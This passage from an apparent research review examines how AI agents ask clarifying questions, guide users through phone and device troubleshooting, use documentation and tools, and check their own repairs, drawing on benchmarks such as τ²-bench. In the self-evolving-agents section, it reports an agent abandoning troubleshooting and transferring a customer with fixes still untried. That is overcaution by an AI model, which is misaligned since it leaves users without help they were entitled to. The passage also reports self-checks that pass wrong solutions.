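The trained model led GPT-5 by three of the 250 problems, so the two performed about equally well, but the trained model asked 41% fewer questions. It used 26.4% of its questions to ask about details of the error, compared with 10.2% for GPT-5. For a bug that put unwanted spaces in a PDF, the trained model began by asking for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output. GPT-5 asked, among other things, whether an intermediate file contained explicit spaces or "TeX glue", a layout detail that few users would know about.

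When the researchers removed the reward for answerable questions, the agent solved 24.4% of the problems, barely more than when it asked no questions. A question the user can't answer therefore helps little, even if it concerns something important.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained a small model to decide whether to ask as well as what to ask. Their main test uses questions about financial tables, about 16% of them ambiguous. For example, a user might ask for a figure without giving the year when the table covers both 2018 and 2019. Each question the model asked earned a reward based on how much the user's reply helped:

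gain = log P(right answer, given the reply) − log P(right answer, without the reply)

A separate, fixed copy of the model calculated these probabilities. This is close to the calculation in the phone-menu example, except that it measures the gain after the reply arrives and counts only movement towards the right answer. The model also received a bonus for asking about an ambiguous question and a penalty for asking about a clear one.

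| Approach | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Score (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer directly | 0% | 0% | 0.312 |
| Always ask first | 100% | 100% | 0.177 |
| Let the untrained model decide | 33% | 41% | 0.481 |
| Train the model to ask | 87% | 26% | 0.795 |

The untrained model asked more often when the question was clear than when it was ambiguous. Training reversed this and raised the score, although part of the gain came from learning to answer ambiguous questions better. A model trained only on example conversations never asked anything and still scored 0.581. Even for the model that had learned to ask, about six in ten of the conversations in which it asked for clarification didn't need any, because most of the questions were clear.

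*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains a model by splitting complete requests into details, hiding some of them, and rewarding questions that recover the useful ones. The improvement carried over to conversations with real people. A developer could try the same method for technical help by taking solved support cases, hiding the version number or the error message, and rewarding the model for asking for it.

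### The cost of asking too much

Questions take up the user's time, and the replies can distract the model. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), agents handled requests from airline and shop customers. Allowing a moderate number of questions raised the success rate from about 15% to over 21%, but allowing more lowered it again. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that as the number of questions rose, success levelled off and users could answer a smaller share of the questions.

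Most of these experiments used simulated users, which may make questions seem less necessary than they are. Li, Cao and colleagues cite a study in which Zhou and colleagues replaced the simulated customers in a support test with 451 people. The simulated customers were wordier and more polite than the people and gave more complete information at the start, so real users are likely to leave out more of what a model needs.

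Simulated users also have no other commitments. In the router calls that Poole and colleagues studied, one caller gave up after 13 minutes to pick up a fiancée and another left after 22 minutes to look after a son, both without a working wireless network.

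## How well do models guide a user through a diagnosis?

Fixing a phone usually takes more than one good question. The model has to choose each check based on the last answer, and the user has to carry out every check and change. The main test of this is the telecom version of τ²-bench, which Barres and colleagues published in June 2025. Most of them worked at Sierra, a company that makes AI customer-service agents.

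### A customer with a mock phone

In the original τ-bench, the simulated customer could only talk to the agent. In τ²-bench, the customer also has a mock phone with 30 functions. Half read something, such as the state of the SIM card, and half change something, such as airplane mode. The agent has 13 functions for the company's records and a policy document that explains how to diagnose common problems.

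GPT-4.1 plays the customer. Its instructions tell it to use a function only when the agent asks for it, to give information gradually, and to object if the agent asks for several actions at once.

The tasks combine small faults. Each fault comes with code that causes it, an action that fixes it and a check that the fix worked. Barres and colleagues generated 2,285 combinations and chose 114 of them, with two to nine faults each. The customer complains of no service, no working mobile data or no way to send picture messages.

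In one published conversation, a customer reports that his phone has shown "No Service" for a few hours. The agent finds his account from the phone number, then asks whether airplane mode is on and whether there are any signal bars. The customer checks the phone and gets ten lines of information, which show that airplane mode is on and the SIM card is invalid. He tells the agent that airplane mode is on and that there is no signal, but doesn't mention the SIM card, which the agent hadn't asked about.

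The agent tells the customer to turn airplane mode off, but the signal doesn't return. It then asks about the SIM card, learns that the phone doesn't recognise it, and tells the customer to take it out and put it back in. The phone then shows full signal. The first check of the phone had shown both faults, but the agent had been told about only one.

The score depends only on the state of the phone and the records at the end. In this case, the agent succeeds if the phone has service, even if its directions were confusing. Each model attempts every task four times, and the basic score, pass^1, is the average share of attempts that succeed.

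A second measure, pass^k, is the chance that a model solves the same task in all of k attempts. Suppose two models each have a pass^1 of 50%. The first always solves the same half of the tasks, so its pass^4 is also 50%. The second has an even chance on every attempt at every task, so its pass^4 is about 6% (0.5⁴). A customer whose problem is among those the first model can solve would prefer that model, because it will succeed every time.

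### What went wrong in 2025

The models did badly at first. GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the telephone tasks, compared with 74% of the retail tasks and 56% of the airline tasks. The customer has nothing to operate in the retail or airline tasks.

Barres and colleagues tested how much of the difficulty came from working through a customer by removing the customer and giving the agent control of the phone. The last column adds the reported differences of 18 and 25 points to the ordinary scores.

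| Model | Guiding the customer | Controlling the phone itself |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 42% | 67% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | No result |

Guiding a customer was clearly harder than working alone, but even with full control of the phone, GPT-4.1 failed about half the tasks and o4-mini a third. The comparison may exaggerate the added difficulty of guiding a customer, because the agent that worked alone received a written summary of the problem and of what would count as success, while an agent with a customer had to find these out by asking.

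In another version, the agent still worked with a customer but received the correct list of actions for both of them. Both models did better than in the ordinary test, and o4-mini improved more than GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 may therefore have had more trouble guiding a customer through a correct plan.

Success fell to nearly zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions. Compounding errors could cause this. If a model had a 70% chance of getting each action right, it would complete 49% of two-action tasks but only 6% of eight-action tasks. Long tasks also have hidden dependencies. A customer who can't send picture messages may first need working mobile data, which needs a network connection.

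### From 34% to 99%

Models now score nearly perfectly on the test. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, a public leaderboard, lists two models from early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% and GPT-5.4 at 98.9%. Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* reports the company's own runs, in which the top three models scored between 98.8% and 99.1%. A score of 99.1% means one failure in 114 tasks. One of the three is GLM-4.7-Flash, a lightweight model, so the test no longer separates the strongest models from much smaller ones.

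These scores are higher than the original test seemed to allow. Annotators who read 50 of the 2025 conversations found three in which the simulated customer made a mistake that prevented the agent from succeeding. At that rate, no agent could score much above 94%. Later testers may have used a more reliable simulated customer, or the 50 conversations may have contained an unusual number of mistakes. The tasks have also been public since June 2025, so newer models may have trained on them or similar ones.

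Even so, going from 34% to 99% is a large improvement in an important skill. Current models can keep track of a long procedure, give one instruction at a time and respond to the result. But the test leaves out much of what makes it hard to help people with their phones.

The test's biggest omission is that its mock phone has no menus. When the agent asks for airplane mode to be turned off, the simulated customer does it by calling the function toggle_airplane_mode, so an agent could score 100% without knowing where any setting is. Yet in the post that announced the test, Barres and colleagues write that an agent can't just say "Turn on data roaming" but has to make sure the user can find their way through the settings. A real customer has to find the setting, and the agent may have learned directions to it from an older version of the phone.

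The customer's level of knowledge has little effect on what they can do, either. Barres and colleagues gave some of the simulated customers one of two personalities. One was a 41-year-old office administrator who is comfortable with ordinary phone features, and the other was a 64-year-old retired librarian who finds technical terms baffling and worries that restarting the phone will delete photos of the grandchildren. Agents tended to do better with the administrator, but they did no better with customers who had no assigned personality than with the librarian. This is hard to explain if the librarian's confusion was the main obstacle.

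Each task had only one personality, so some of these differences may come from the tasks themselves. The librarian also has the same 30 functions as the administrator and can use any of them correctly once the request is clear. Barres and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't explicitly model the gap between an expert and a novice, which requires the expert to work out how the novice understands the problem and adapt the explanation.

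Artificial Analysis also lists a newer test with a related name, τ³-Banking, in which an agent must search a large, unstructured collection of documents and then carry out several steps to resolve a bank customer's request. It mostly tests a different skill from its predecessor, because the challenge is to find the right procedure rather than to get someone else to carry it out.

### Real people in place of the simulated customer

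The agent in the John Smith conversation had an easy customer. The simulator playing the customer was instructed to express mild frustration after the first fix failed, but it reported that the phone still had no signal and asked what to try next.

Two studies have measured how far simulated customers differ from people, using the retail and airline tasks of the original τ-bench. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. They also ran the same tasks with 31 models as the customer. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one.

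Simulated customers made the agent's job easier because they were more polite and gave fuller information than people did. People sometimes complained or accused the agent of being ridiculous, while simulated customers were more likely to change their approach politely. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages contained polite language, compared with 15% of people's, and only 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's.

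A lower success rate doesn't prove that a simulated customer is realistic. Four of the 31 models had special training to imitate users or human behaviour, and the agent did worse with them than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the four models' difficulty following their role instructions.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found errors in both directions. The researchers first had GPT-4o play both the agent and the customer five times in each retail task. They then chose 18 tasks, three for each number of successes from zero to five, and had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer. Each person did four of the tasks with GPT-4o as the agent.

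By design, the agent's average success rate with simulated customers was 50%. With the American participants it was 45.2%, but averaging hides larger differences.

| Tasks | Success with simulated customers | Success with American participants |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest level | 0% | 30.8% |
| Fourth of six levels | 60% | 39.0% |
| All levels, averaged | 50% | 45.2% |

The result for the hardest tasks partly reflects how the researchers chose them. A task that the agent would solve 20% of the time has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of five failures in a row. The agent was probably just unlucky on some of the hardest tasks and would have done better on them in a second round, even with simulated customers. Good luck would similarly inflate the scores on the easiest tasks. Luck is a less convincing explanation for the 21-point difference at the fourth level, although that level has only three tasks.

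Seshadri and colleagues also examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people to see who caused the failures. With simulated customers, the agent alone caused 49% of the failures and the customer alone caused 40%. With people, the figures were 24% and 62%. People misunderstood the agent, left things out or did only part of what they needed to do. A developer who looks only at simulated conversations would therefore focus on the agent's own mistakes and see less of the most common problem, which is that the agent doesn't notice or repair the user's mistakes.

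A simulated customer also represents some groups of people better than others. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among those aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the 33.4% comes from only 22 people. A developer who tests with one simulated customer won't see this difference. On all 115 retail tasks, GPT-4o's score as the agent also varied from 67.0% to 75.9% depending on which of four models played the customer.

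It isn't clear that better instructions can make simulated customers realistic. Seshadri and colleagues found that telling the simulator to be less polite brought its results closer to those of some groups it had represented badly. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini a fuller description of how people behave and tested it on 50 tasks. The model became more human in some of its habits, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale, where people compared with one another scored 92.7.

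Another problem is that the automatic scoring often disagrees with people's judgments. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people judged that 71% of the conversations the software marked as failures had succeeded, and that a third of those it marked as successes had failed or only partly succeeded. The software checks for one exact final state of the shop's or airline's records, but a customer may be satisfied with another outcome. The telephone test is probably less prone to this problem, since a customer with no service mostly wants it back.

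Neither study included the telephone tasks, so we can't simply subtract 14 points from a score of 99%. The difference could be larger on those tasks, because a phone customer has to act as well as talk and so has more chances to make a mistake. Barres and colleagues report that their simulated phone customer made errors in 16% of conversations, compared with 40% for the retail customer and 47% for the airline customer. They counted any departure from the simulator's instructions as an error, so the lower rate means that the phone customer followed its instructions more closely. That makes the test more repeatable, but it doesn't show that the customer behaved more like a person.

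The participants weren't real customers, either. They followed written roles, and nothing of their own was broken. Somebody whose phone has stopped working might be more careful or more impatient than they were.

### Replies that don't fit the procedure

The policy document in τ²-bench covers every fault the customer can have, but a real user may report something that no document anticipated. *DIAGFLOWBENCH* (Gil de Avalle, Maruster and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to such reports, using 50 flowcharts from a manufacturer's maintenance manuals. The flowcharts have 31 steps on average and cover problems such as a conveyor belt that won't run straight.

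Suppose a model is guiding an operator through a flowchart, and the next question is whether the belt drifts to the left or the right. The operator replies that the motor smells of burning. If no branch covers the smell, the model should say so, ask for more information or refer the problem to somebody else. It might instead invent a step, or pick a real one that the operator's message gives no reason to choose, such as adjusting a roller. Gil de Avalle and colleagues call the second error forced mapping.

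They created 1,676 conversations in matching pairs. Every operator reply fits the flowchart in one conversation of each pair, while the other also includes replies that don't. Ten models received the whole flowchart and were told, among other things, not to choose a step when nothing matched. The table shows the lowest and highest results.

| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the correct next step when the reply fitted | 70.1% | 85.0% |
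| Invented a step when the reply didn't fit | 2.2% | 8.6% |
| Chose a real but unsupported step | 15.7% | 67.4% |
| Correctly chose no step | 27.4% | 81.3% |

Giving a model the procedure therefore almost stopped it from inventing steps, but it still gave wrong directions. These errors may be harder to catch than an invented menu item, because a user who looks up a real step from the wrong part of the manual will find it there and can carry it out.

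Models handled unrelated questions best, and one correctly chose no step 98.5% of the time. They had the most trouble with symptoms that resembled those in the flowchart but had no branch of their own. Gil de Avalle and colleagues think that shared words lead the model to pick a step. If so, users who borrow the manual's vocabulary could be more likely to get a wrong answer. When a model's only task was to spot replies that fit no step, it wrongly matched fewer of them to one, but still a substantial share.

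The instructions were partly responsible, since they required the model to name the next step every time and listed the exception as one rule among several. Support companies write similar instructions, so the problem is realistic. But most of the models were small or old by late-2026 standards, including the two commercial ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini. Neither size nor age predicted the results. Llama 3.3 70B performed best, ahead of two newer Llama models.

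After a model had mishandled a reply, it chose the correct next step only 1% to 9% of the time. This may understate how well models can recover, because the operator's lines came from a fixed script. If the model wrongly told the operator to adjust a roller, the next message continued as if it hadn't. A real operator would probably say that the adjustment hadn't helped or ask why it was necessary, and either response could help the model correct its mistake.

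### Vague answers and repeated questions

Users also give answers that fit the procedure but are hard to interpret, and some later realise they were mistaken. *JFTA-Bench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes both difficulties in a test based on 126 fault trees, which start with a symptom and branch into possible causes. For a light that won't turn on, the first branches are an open switch and a closed one. If the switch is closed, the next branches are faults in the power supply, the wiring, the bulb and the switch itself.

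The trees in the test are much larger, with 140 entries on average, and several faults may be present at once. The tested model receives the tree and can ask about one possible fault at a time or suggest a repair. A small model trained to be vague plays the user, describing what it notices without clearly confirming or ruling out a fault. The user later corrects an earlier statement, and the tested model has to return to that point and follow a different branch. The tested model succeeds only if it finds every fault.

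On a sample of 372 cases, the results were:

| Model | Found all the faults | With one or two faults | With five or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 70.5% | 41.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% | 65.6% | 43.7% |
| GPT-5 | 50.3% | 56.6% | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41.4% | 55.7% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.0% | 34.4% | 24.6% |

Gemini led Claude by three cases, so the two were about equally good. For every model except Qwen3-32B, the most common error was poor planning, which accounted for 49% to 60% of wrong actions. A typical example was repeating a question the user had already answered. In its written reasoning, the model had often interpreted the answer correctly and determined whether the fault was present, but it still didn't move on.

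The vague answers were therefore less of an obstacle than the models' failure to use what they had already worked out. The models also sometimes confused what the user said before a correction with what the user said after it. With most of the models, these conversations lasted about 50 turns, far more than most people would tolerate. A person who had to answer the same question twice might well give up before the model found the fault.

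All five models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better, as they did on τ²-bench. But the two tests can't be compared directly, because the customer in τ²-bench, which models have solved, speaks clearly and never takes anything back. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote most of the fault trees and experts checked them, so the trees may also be tidier than the ones engineers use.

### Looking in Settings for the name of a function

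An example from October 2026 includes the menus that τ²-bench leaves out. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that write lessons for themselves after failed tasks and use them later. One of their tests was a corrected version of τ²-bench.

In one conversation, an agent told the simulated customer to check the network by looking in the phone's settings for an option called "check_network_status", which is the name of a function in the test's software. It later told the customer to look for "run_speed_test". The customer looked everywhere, couldn't find it and asked whether there was another way. By then the agent had counted at least eight failed attempts. In its reasoning, it recognised that the customer had been looking for "menu options that don't exist in the way I've been describing them".

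The agent could then have asked in plain words for a speed test. Instead, it applied a lesson from an earlier failure, which was to stop troubleshooting and transfer the customer to a human after three unsuccessful explanations. It left three possible repairs untried, including turning off airplane mode. Applying the same lesson had already done harm in another conversation, where the customer asked exactly which buttons to press. The agent had decided to give simple, concrete directions, but it followed the lesson and transferred the customer.

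These are single conversations, and the researchers chose tasks that the model had already failed three times, so they don't show how often agents give customers the names of functions. A different simulated customer might have understood the name and run the function, and the test would have recorded no problem.

Zhao and colleagues also reviewed the lessons that agents drew from their failures in τ²-bench. In 39% to 53% of the updates they checked, depending on the model and method, the agent overlooked the real cause of the failure or blamed something else. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest figure. The lesson about three explanations treats the customer's confusion as a sign that there is nothing left to try, and includes no instruction to check whether the agent's own directions caused the confusion.

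## What changes when the model can inspect the system itself?

In an ordinary chat, the model learns about the user's system only through the user. An agent can sometimes inspect the system directly. Anthropic describes Claude Code, its programming agent, as able to read files, run commands and make changes while the user watches or steps away. Such an agent can settle many questions without asking the user, as long as it does check and checks the right system.

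### Four kinds of access

A chatbot's directions can be wrong because the product has changed since training, because the answer depends on one person's device, or because the model is guessing. The table shows which of these problems each kind of access solves. All four kinds of access also reduce guessing if the model uses them.

| Access | Gap it closes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching current documentation | The product has changed | Which version this user has |
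| Reading local files | The answer depends on this device | Whether the running program matches the files |
| Running commands | The answer depends on this device | What to do about an unfamiliar result |
| Viewing a shared screen | The answer depends on this device | Where a missing item has gone |

An agent can learn the state of a user's copy of a product only by inspecting it, because documentation describes the product in general. Even with Apple's newest guide, an agent could misdirect the owner of an old iPhone. An agent that could see the phone would notice the older layout, but might need an older guide to know what to do next. Sometimes a command that inspects the system also makes a guide unnecessary. For example, an agent can check whether the installed copy of PyTorch has torch.special.i0, and the result will be correct however old the model's knowledge is.

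An agent may also have to choose how to inspect the system. *OpenGCUA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Alibaba that lets a model request a screenshot or an accessibility tree, which is a list of the elements in a window with their names and values. The model also receives the output of any commands it runs. When two models could choose when to take a screenshot, their scores on a set of computer tasks rose slightly, from 62.4 to 64.3 for one and from 56.7 to 58.1 for the other, although both took more steps. The text output was evidently enough for them much of the time.

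### Tests of supplied documentation

Two companies tested in early 2026 whether current documentation helps coding agents. Both tested their own products.

Vercel makes Next.js, a framework for building websites. Its *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* reports a January test on functions that were new in Next.js 16 and missing from the models' training data. Vercel supplied the documentation in two ways. One was a skill, a package of instructions and documents that an agent opens if it decides it needs them. The other was AGENTS.md, a text file in the project folder that the agent receives on every turn. This file contained an index of the documentation for the project's version of Next.js and an instruction to prefer those documents to knowledge from training.

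| Documentation | Overall pass rate | Passed the behaviour tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 63% |
| Skill | 53% | 58% |
| Skill, with an instruction to use it | 79% | 84% |
| Index in AGENTS.md | 100% | 100% |

The skill alone made no difference overall, and in 56% of cases the agent never opened it. With an explicit instruction, the agent opened it more than 95% of the time, but the results depended on the wording. When Vercel told the agent that it must use the skill, the agent wrote one page correctly but missed a necessary change to the project's configuration. It got both right when told to explore the project first. The documentation covered Next.js, so the agent still had to look at the project itself.

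Vercel suggests that AGENTS.md works better because the agent has no decision to make. That can't be the whole explanation, because the file contained only an index and the agent still had to decide to open the documents. The instruction to prefer the documents may have contributed to the better result, but Vercel reports no test of the index without that instruction. The test was also small. All the percentages in the table fit a set of 19 tasks, in which case the gap between 79% and 100% is four tasks.

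A later run covered more models. Next.js' *AI Agent Evaluations* gives results from March 2026 for 12 combinations of model and agent on 21 tasks. Every combination did better with the documentation, and the average success rate rose from 64% to 88%. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 71% to 100%, GPT-5.4 from 86% to 95%, and Kimi K2.5 from 19% to 52%. A note describes the second figure in each pair as showing the additional tasks that agents passed with the documentation, so it may not subtract any tasks that the documentation caused them to fail.

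*Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills* (Schmid and McDonald, 2026) describes a Google test that used 117 requests for programs that call its Gemini models. Schmid and McDonald gave the models a skill that lists the current models and software kits, shows sample code and links to the documentation, along with a tool for opening those links. Without the skill, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash passed 6.8% of the time. Google reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate rose from 28.2% without the skill to 96.6% with it. The older Gemini 2.5 models improved much less, which Schmid and McDonald attribute to weaker reasoning.

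A program failed this test if it used one of Google's old software kits, so a pass doesn't mean that the program worked. The test is suitable for measuring whether a model has stopped using outdated knowledge, but it provides little evidence of whether the model used the new kit correctly. Ashik and colleagues studied other libraries and found that many programs that adopt a change still don't run.

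It is also unclear why Google's models readily used their skill when Vercel's agent usually didn't use its own. It may have helped that Google's requests were all about Gemini, or that its models received the standing instructions from Google's coding agent.

Supplied documentation can go out of date too. Schmid and McDonald warn that users have to update skills by hand, so an outdated one could eventually do more harm than good. Google also runs a server that lets agents search its live documentation. That solves the problem for anyone on the newest version, but current pages can mislead an agent working on an older project.

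Next.js now avoids both problems by including its documentation in the framework. According to Next.js, versions 16.2 and later install documents that match the code, and an upgrade replaces both. Since version 16.3, the framework has also added an instruction to AGENTS.md, under the heading "This is NOT the Next.js you know", for agents to read the relevant guide before writing any code. An agent that follows it gets documentation for the version installed on the user's computer. A chatbot user would need the same for their version of iOS.

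### Access that goes unused

Chatbots can fail to use web search, just as Vercel's agent failed to use its skill. In January 2026, hours after the United States attacked Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, Wired asked ChatGPT about it, and it replied, "That didn't happen." Wired attributed this answer to the model's knowledge cutoff.

The Tow Center, which studies journalism at Columbia University, disagreed. Two days after the attack, it asked ChatGPT the same question, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. The centre argues in Columbia Journalism Review that OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model so quickly, so it attributes the earlier failure to ChatGPT not searching. This is a reasonable inference, but two conversations can't show how often ChatGPT skips a search it needs.

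Searching takes time and computing power, so AI companies use automated systems to decide which questions need it. These systems can misjudge a question. Perplexity, an AI search company, told Wired that something had led its system to flag a user's question as "likely fraud" and spend less effort on it. Perplexity's answer then suggested that the user had probably seen misinformation. The decision is hardest when the model's knowledge is out of date, because a model that doesn't know a fact has changed has little reason to look it up. Users can avoid this problem by explicitly asking for a search.

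A search can also fail to settle the question. The coding assistant that got the Bessel problem wrong had to find out whether PyTorch 1.10 includes torch.special.i0. According to the record reproduced by Misra and colleagues, it searched the web three times, found no clear confirmation, and wrote its own version of the function from the mathematical definition. For large inputs it used a rough approximation, which is off by about 0.6% at 20, while the tests allowed an error of 0.001%.

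A one-line command on a computer with PyTorch 1.10 would have confirmed that the function exists. Another agent in the study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with DuckDuckGo search, solved 41.7% of the problems when it couldn't run its code and 55.3% when it could.

Developers try to prevent such failures with standing instructions. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* includes a sample instruction for Claude to find missing details with its tools instead of guessing. *Official Claude Prompting*, a Substack post, reproduces a stricter instruction for Claude Opus 4.5, which sometimes proposed solutions without reading the files. This instruction includes the line "Do not speculate about code you have not inspected" and requires Claude to open any file the user mentions before explaining it.

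Newer models may need less urging to use tools. Anthropic's guide warns that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 may overuse them if the instructions are too forceful. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's standing instructions for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. Anthropic may have kept the instructions to read files first, so this result doesn't show that they are useless.

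### Inspecting the wrong system

An agent can inspect a system carefully and still get the wrong answer if the system isn't the user's. Many coding agents run in the cloud, on a copy of the user's project. Anthropic's *Use Claude Code on the web* explains that a session started from the user's terminal copies the project from GitHub, not from the user's computer, so it lacks any changes the user hasn't uploaded. If the project isn't connected to GitHub, Claude Code uploads the local version but leaves out files the user hasn't added to the project's history. In most cases, it also leaves out recent changes to files that usually hold passwords and keys.

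Suppose a website stops working because its owner mistyped a database password in one of these files. The cloud agent has either the previous version of the file or no copy of it. It may run the site successfully and report that nothing is wrong, or it may blame the missing file, even though the file exists on the owner's computer. Claude Code names the files it leaves out of an upload, which gives the owner a clue.

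The user's report should then count for more than the agent's inspection. If the owner says that the site fails on their laptop, a successful run in the cloud is evidence that the two systems differ. The agent should ask the owner to run a command on the laptop or upload the latest changes, just as a chatbot would have to ask for a version number. Kiro's *Configuration Sync* notes that the coding agent's cloud sessions also cannot access the user's machine.

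Even on the right computer, the agent may look at the wrong window. Zhou, Li and colleagues point out that tests usually start from a prepared state and give the agent sole use of the computer. On a real computer, the user may be working at the same time, windows move while the model is reasoning, and a folder may contain several files with similar names.

In one shopping task, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max was working with an Amazon page but took a screenshot of the whole desktop. The screenshot showed a login page for Taobao, another shopping site, which was in front of the Amazon page. The model then brought Amazon to the front and took another screenshot. GPT-6 Astra requested an image of the Amazon page directly. Qwen made the same mistake as a user who sends a screenshot of the wrong screen.

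Zhou, Li and colleagues also compared models on four tasks on a real Mac: solving puzzles in a workbook, filling in a visa form, checking snacks against dietary restrictions, and comparing hotels. The table covers one selected run per task. The step counts and estimated costs are averages.

| Model | Tasks completed | Steps per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 of 4 | 34.5 | $18.29 |
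| Claude Opus 5 | 3 of 4 | 52.3 | $17.12 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 3 of 4 | 50.8 | $1.49 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 of 4 | 36.0 | $0.66 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 2 of 4 | 67.3 | $0.12 |

Four tasks are too few to rank the models, as the researchers acknowledge. But the results show that current models can complete long tasks on a user's own computer, and that the one that did best on these tasks was expensive.

### What stays with the user

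An agent can learn little about one device by inspecting another. An agent on a laptop can find that the internet connection has failed, but it can't see which lights are on at the router or whether somebody has unplugged a cable. It can check a printer's settings and the file it sent to the printer, but somebody has to look at the paper to find any smudges.

The agent also sees mainly the system's current state. Logs and file dates record some past events, but they may not show that the user dropped the phone, changed internet provider or let a child play with the settings. The iPhone owner remembered that Apple Intelligence had worked when the phone was their father's, a clue that the current Settings screen didn't contain.

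Developers can give the agent direct access to some of this evidence. For example, Next.js now copies errors from the browser into the terminal, where coding agents can read them. Previously, a user might have had to open the browser's error console and paste the messages into a chat.

Other things must still come from the user because they are decisions. In the system that Zhou, Li and colleagues built, the agent can call a function to ask the user for help with a login, for clarification when it can't tell which of several things the user means, or for permission to take an action with serious consequences.

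### Whether the fix worked

An agent can test its own repair, but a successful test is weaker evidence that the repair works than it seems. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents that work by typing commands. They used language models to find where in each record the agent first had a complete solution and to classify the result of its later checks. Then they recreated that solution and ran the task's official test on it, so they could compare the agent's conclusion with whether the solution was right.

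The agents checked their work 99.53% of the time. When a check reported an error, there was one 92.65% of the time. But the checks caught only 61.43% of wrong solutions, and when they found no error, the solution was right just 51.52% of the time.

The last figure is low partly because the tasks were hard. If 30 of an agent's first 100 solutions are right, then at the rates Luo and colleagues measured, about 27 of those 30 pass the agent's checks, but so do about 27 of the 70 wrong ones. Only about half of the solutions that pass are right. If 90 of the 100 were right, about 81 right solutions and four wrong ones would pass, so about 95% of those that passed would be right. An agent's own check is therefore much better evidence for a routine repair than for a difficult one, assuming that the checks are equally good in both cases.

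The agents fixed only 49.36% of the errors they detected, with individual agents' rates ranging from 24% to 76%. Even so, the work they did after their first complete solution raised their success rates by 25.4 percentage points on average.

Some checks miss an error because they test only the part of the task that the agent thought of. In an earlier run of the workbook task, Qwen3.8-Max wrote a program that answered 85 of the 125 questions. The program reported the number 85, but the model didn't compare it with the number of questions. It left 40 cells empty, which anyone scrolling through the workbook would have seen.

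That makes the user's check valuable, especially if the user tries what they originally wanted to do. An agent may confirm that a printer driver is installed, while the user can confirm that a page prints. Users make mistakes too. Van Harten and colleagues found people who had changed the wrong password and concluded that they had followed the advice. The agent should therefore name a specific result to look for instead of asking whether everything is fine.

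### The costs of access

An agent that can look for evidence may see much more than it needs. A screenshot of the whole desktop can include a private message in another window, which capturing a single window usually avoids. Permissions can also be broader than users expect. According to Anthropic, a cloud session can reach every project that the connected GitHub account can see, including projects where the user never installed the Claude app. A company that wants to limit this has to restrict the account on GitHub.

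It also matters what information leaves the computer. An optional Next.js feature lets coding agents draft reports about faults in the framework. The agent tries to remove code, addresses and personal details, then opens the draft in the browser. Nothing goes to Vercel until the user presses a button. The user's review is the main safeguard because the agent may miss something.

The more serious risk is that the agent changes something. Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, note that such agents can modify files and place orders. They reviewed eleven agents, interviewed eight practitioners, and watched 20 people use a mock agent that a researcher secretly operated. They identify user control as one of four main design concerns. A designer has to decide, for example, whether an agent should keep asking for input or finish the task and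 then report. Frequent requests give the user more chances to stop a mistake, but they use up some of the time the agent saves.

One solution is to separate inspecting the system from changing it. In plan mode, Claude Code reads files and runs commands to explore, then proposes a plan without editing the source code. Anthropic's guide also has a sample instruction telling Claude not to change files unless the user clearly asks. These measures suit diagnosis, where the agent mostly needs to read, but they aren't complete protection because a command the agent runs to investigate can have side effects.

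Working on a copy limits the damage in another way. Classmethod's *What I learned from using Claude Code on the web* argues that malicious software could spread across a developer's whole machine, whereas in a cloud session the harm stays within one project. That may be too optimistic, because a session can reach the account's other projects. The copy does keep the agent away from the rest of the user's computer, but the agent can therefore miss the cause of a fault there.

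Giving a model access to a phone may not be worth the trouble for a question about a menu, because the user can check the screen in a few seconds. Access is more useful when the evidence is long or technical, such as thousands of lines of logs or the exact versions of 50 libraries. An agent can read these faster and more accurately than a user can describe them.
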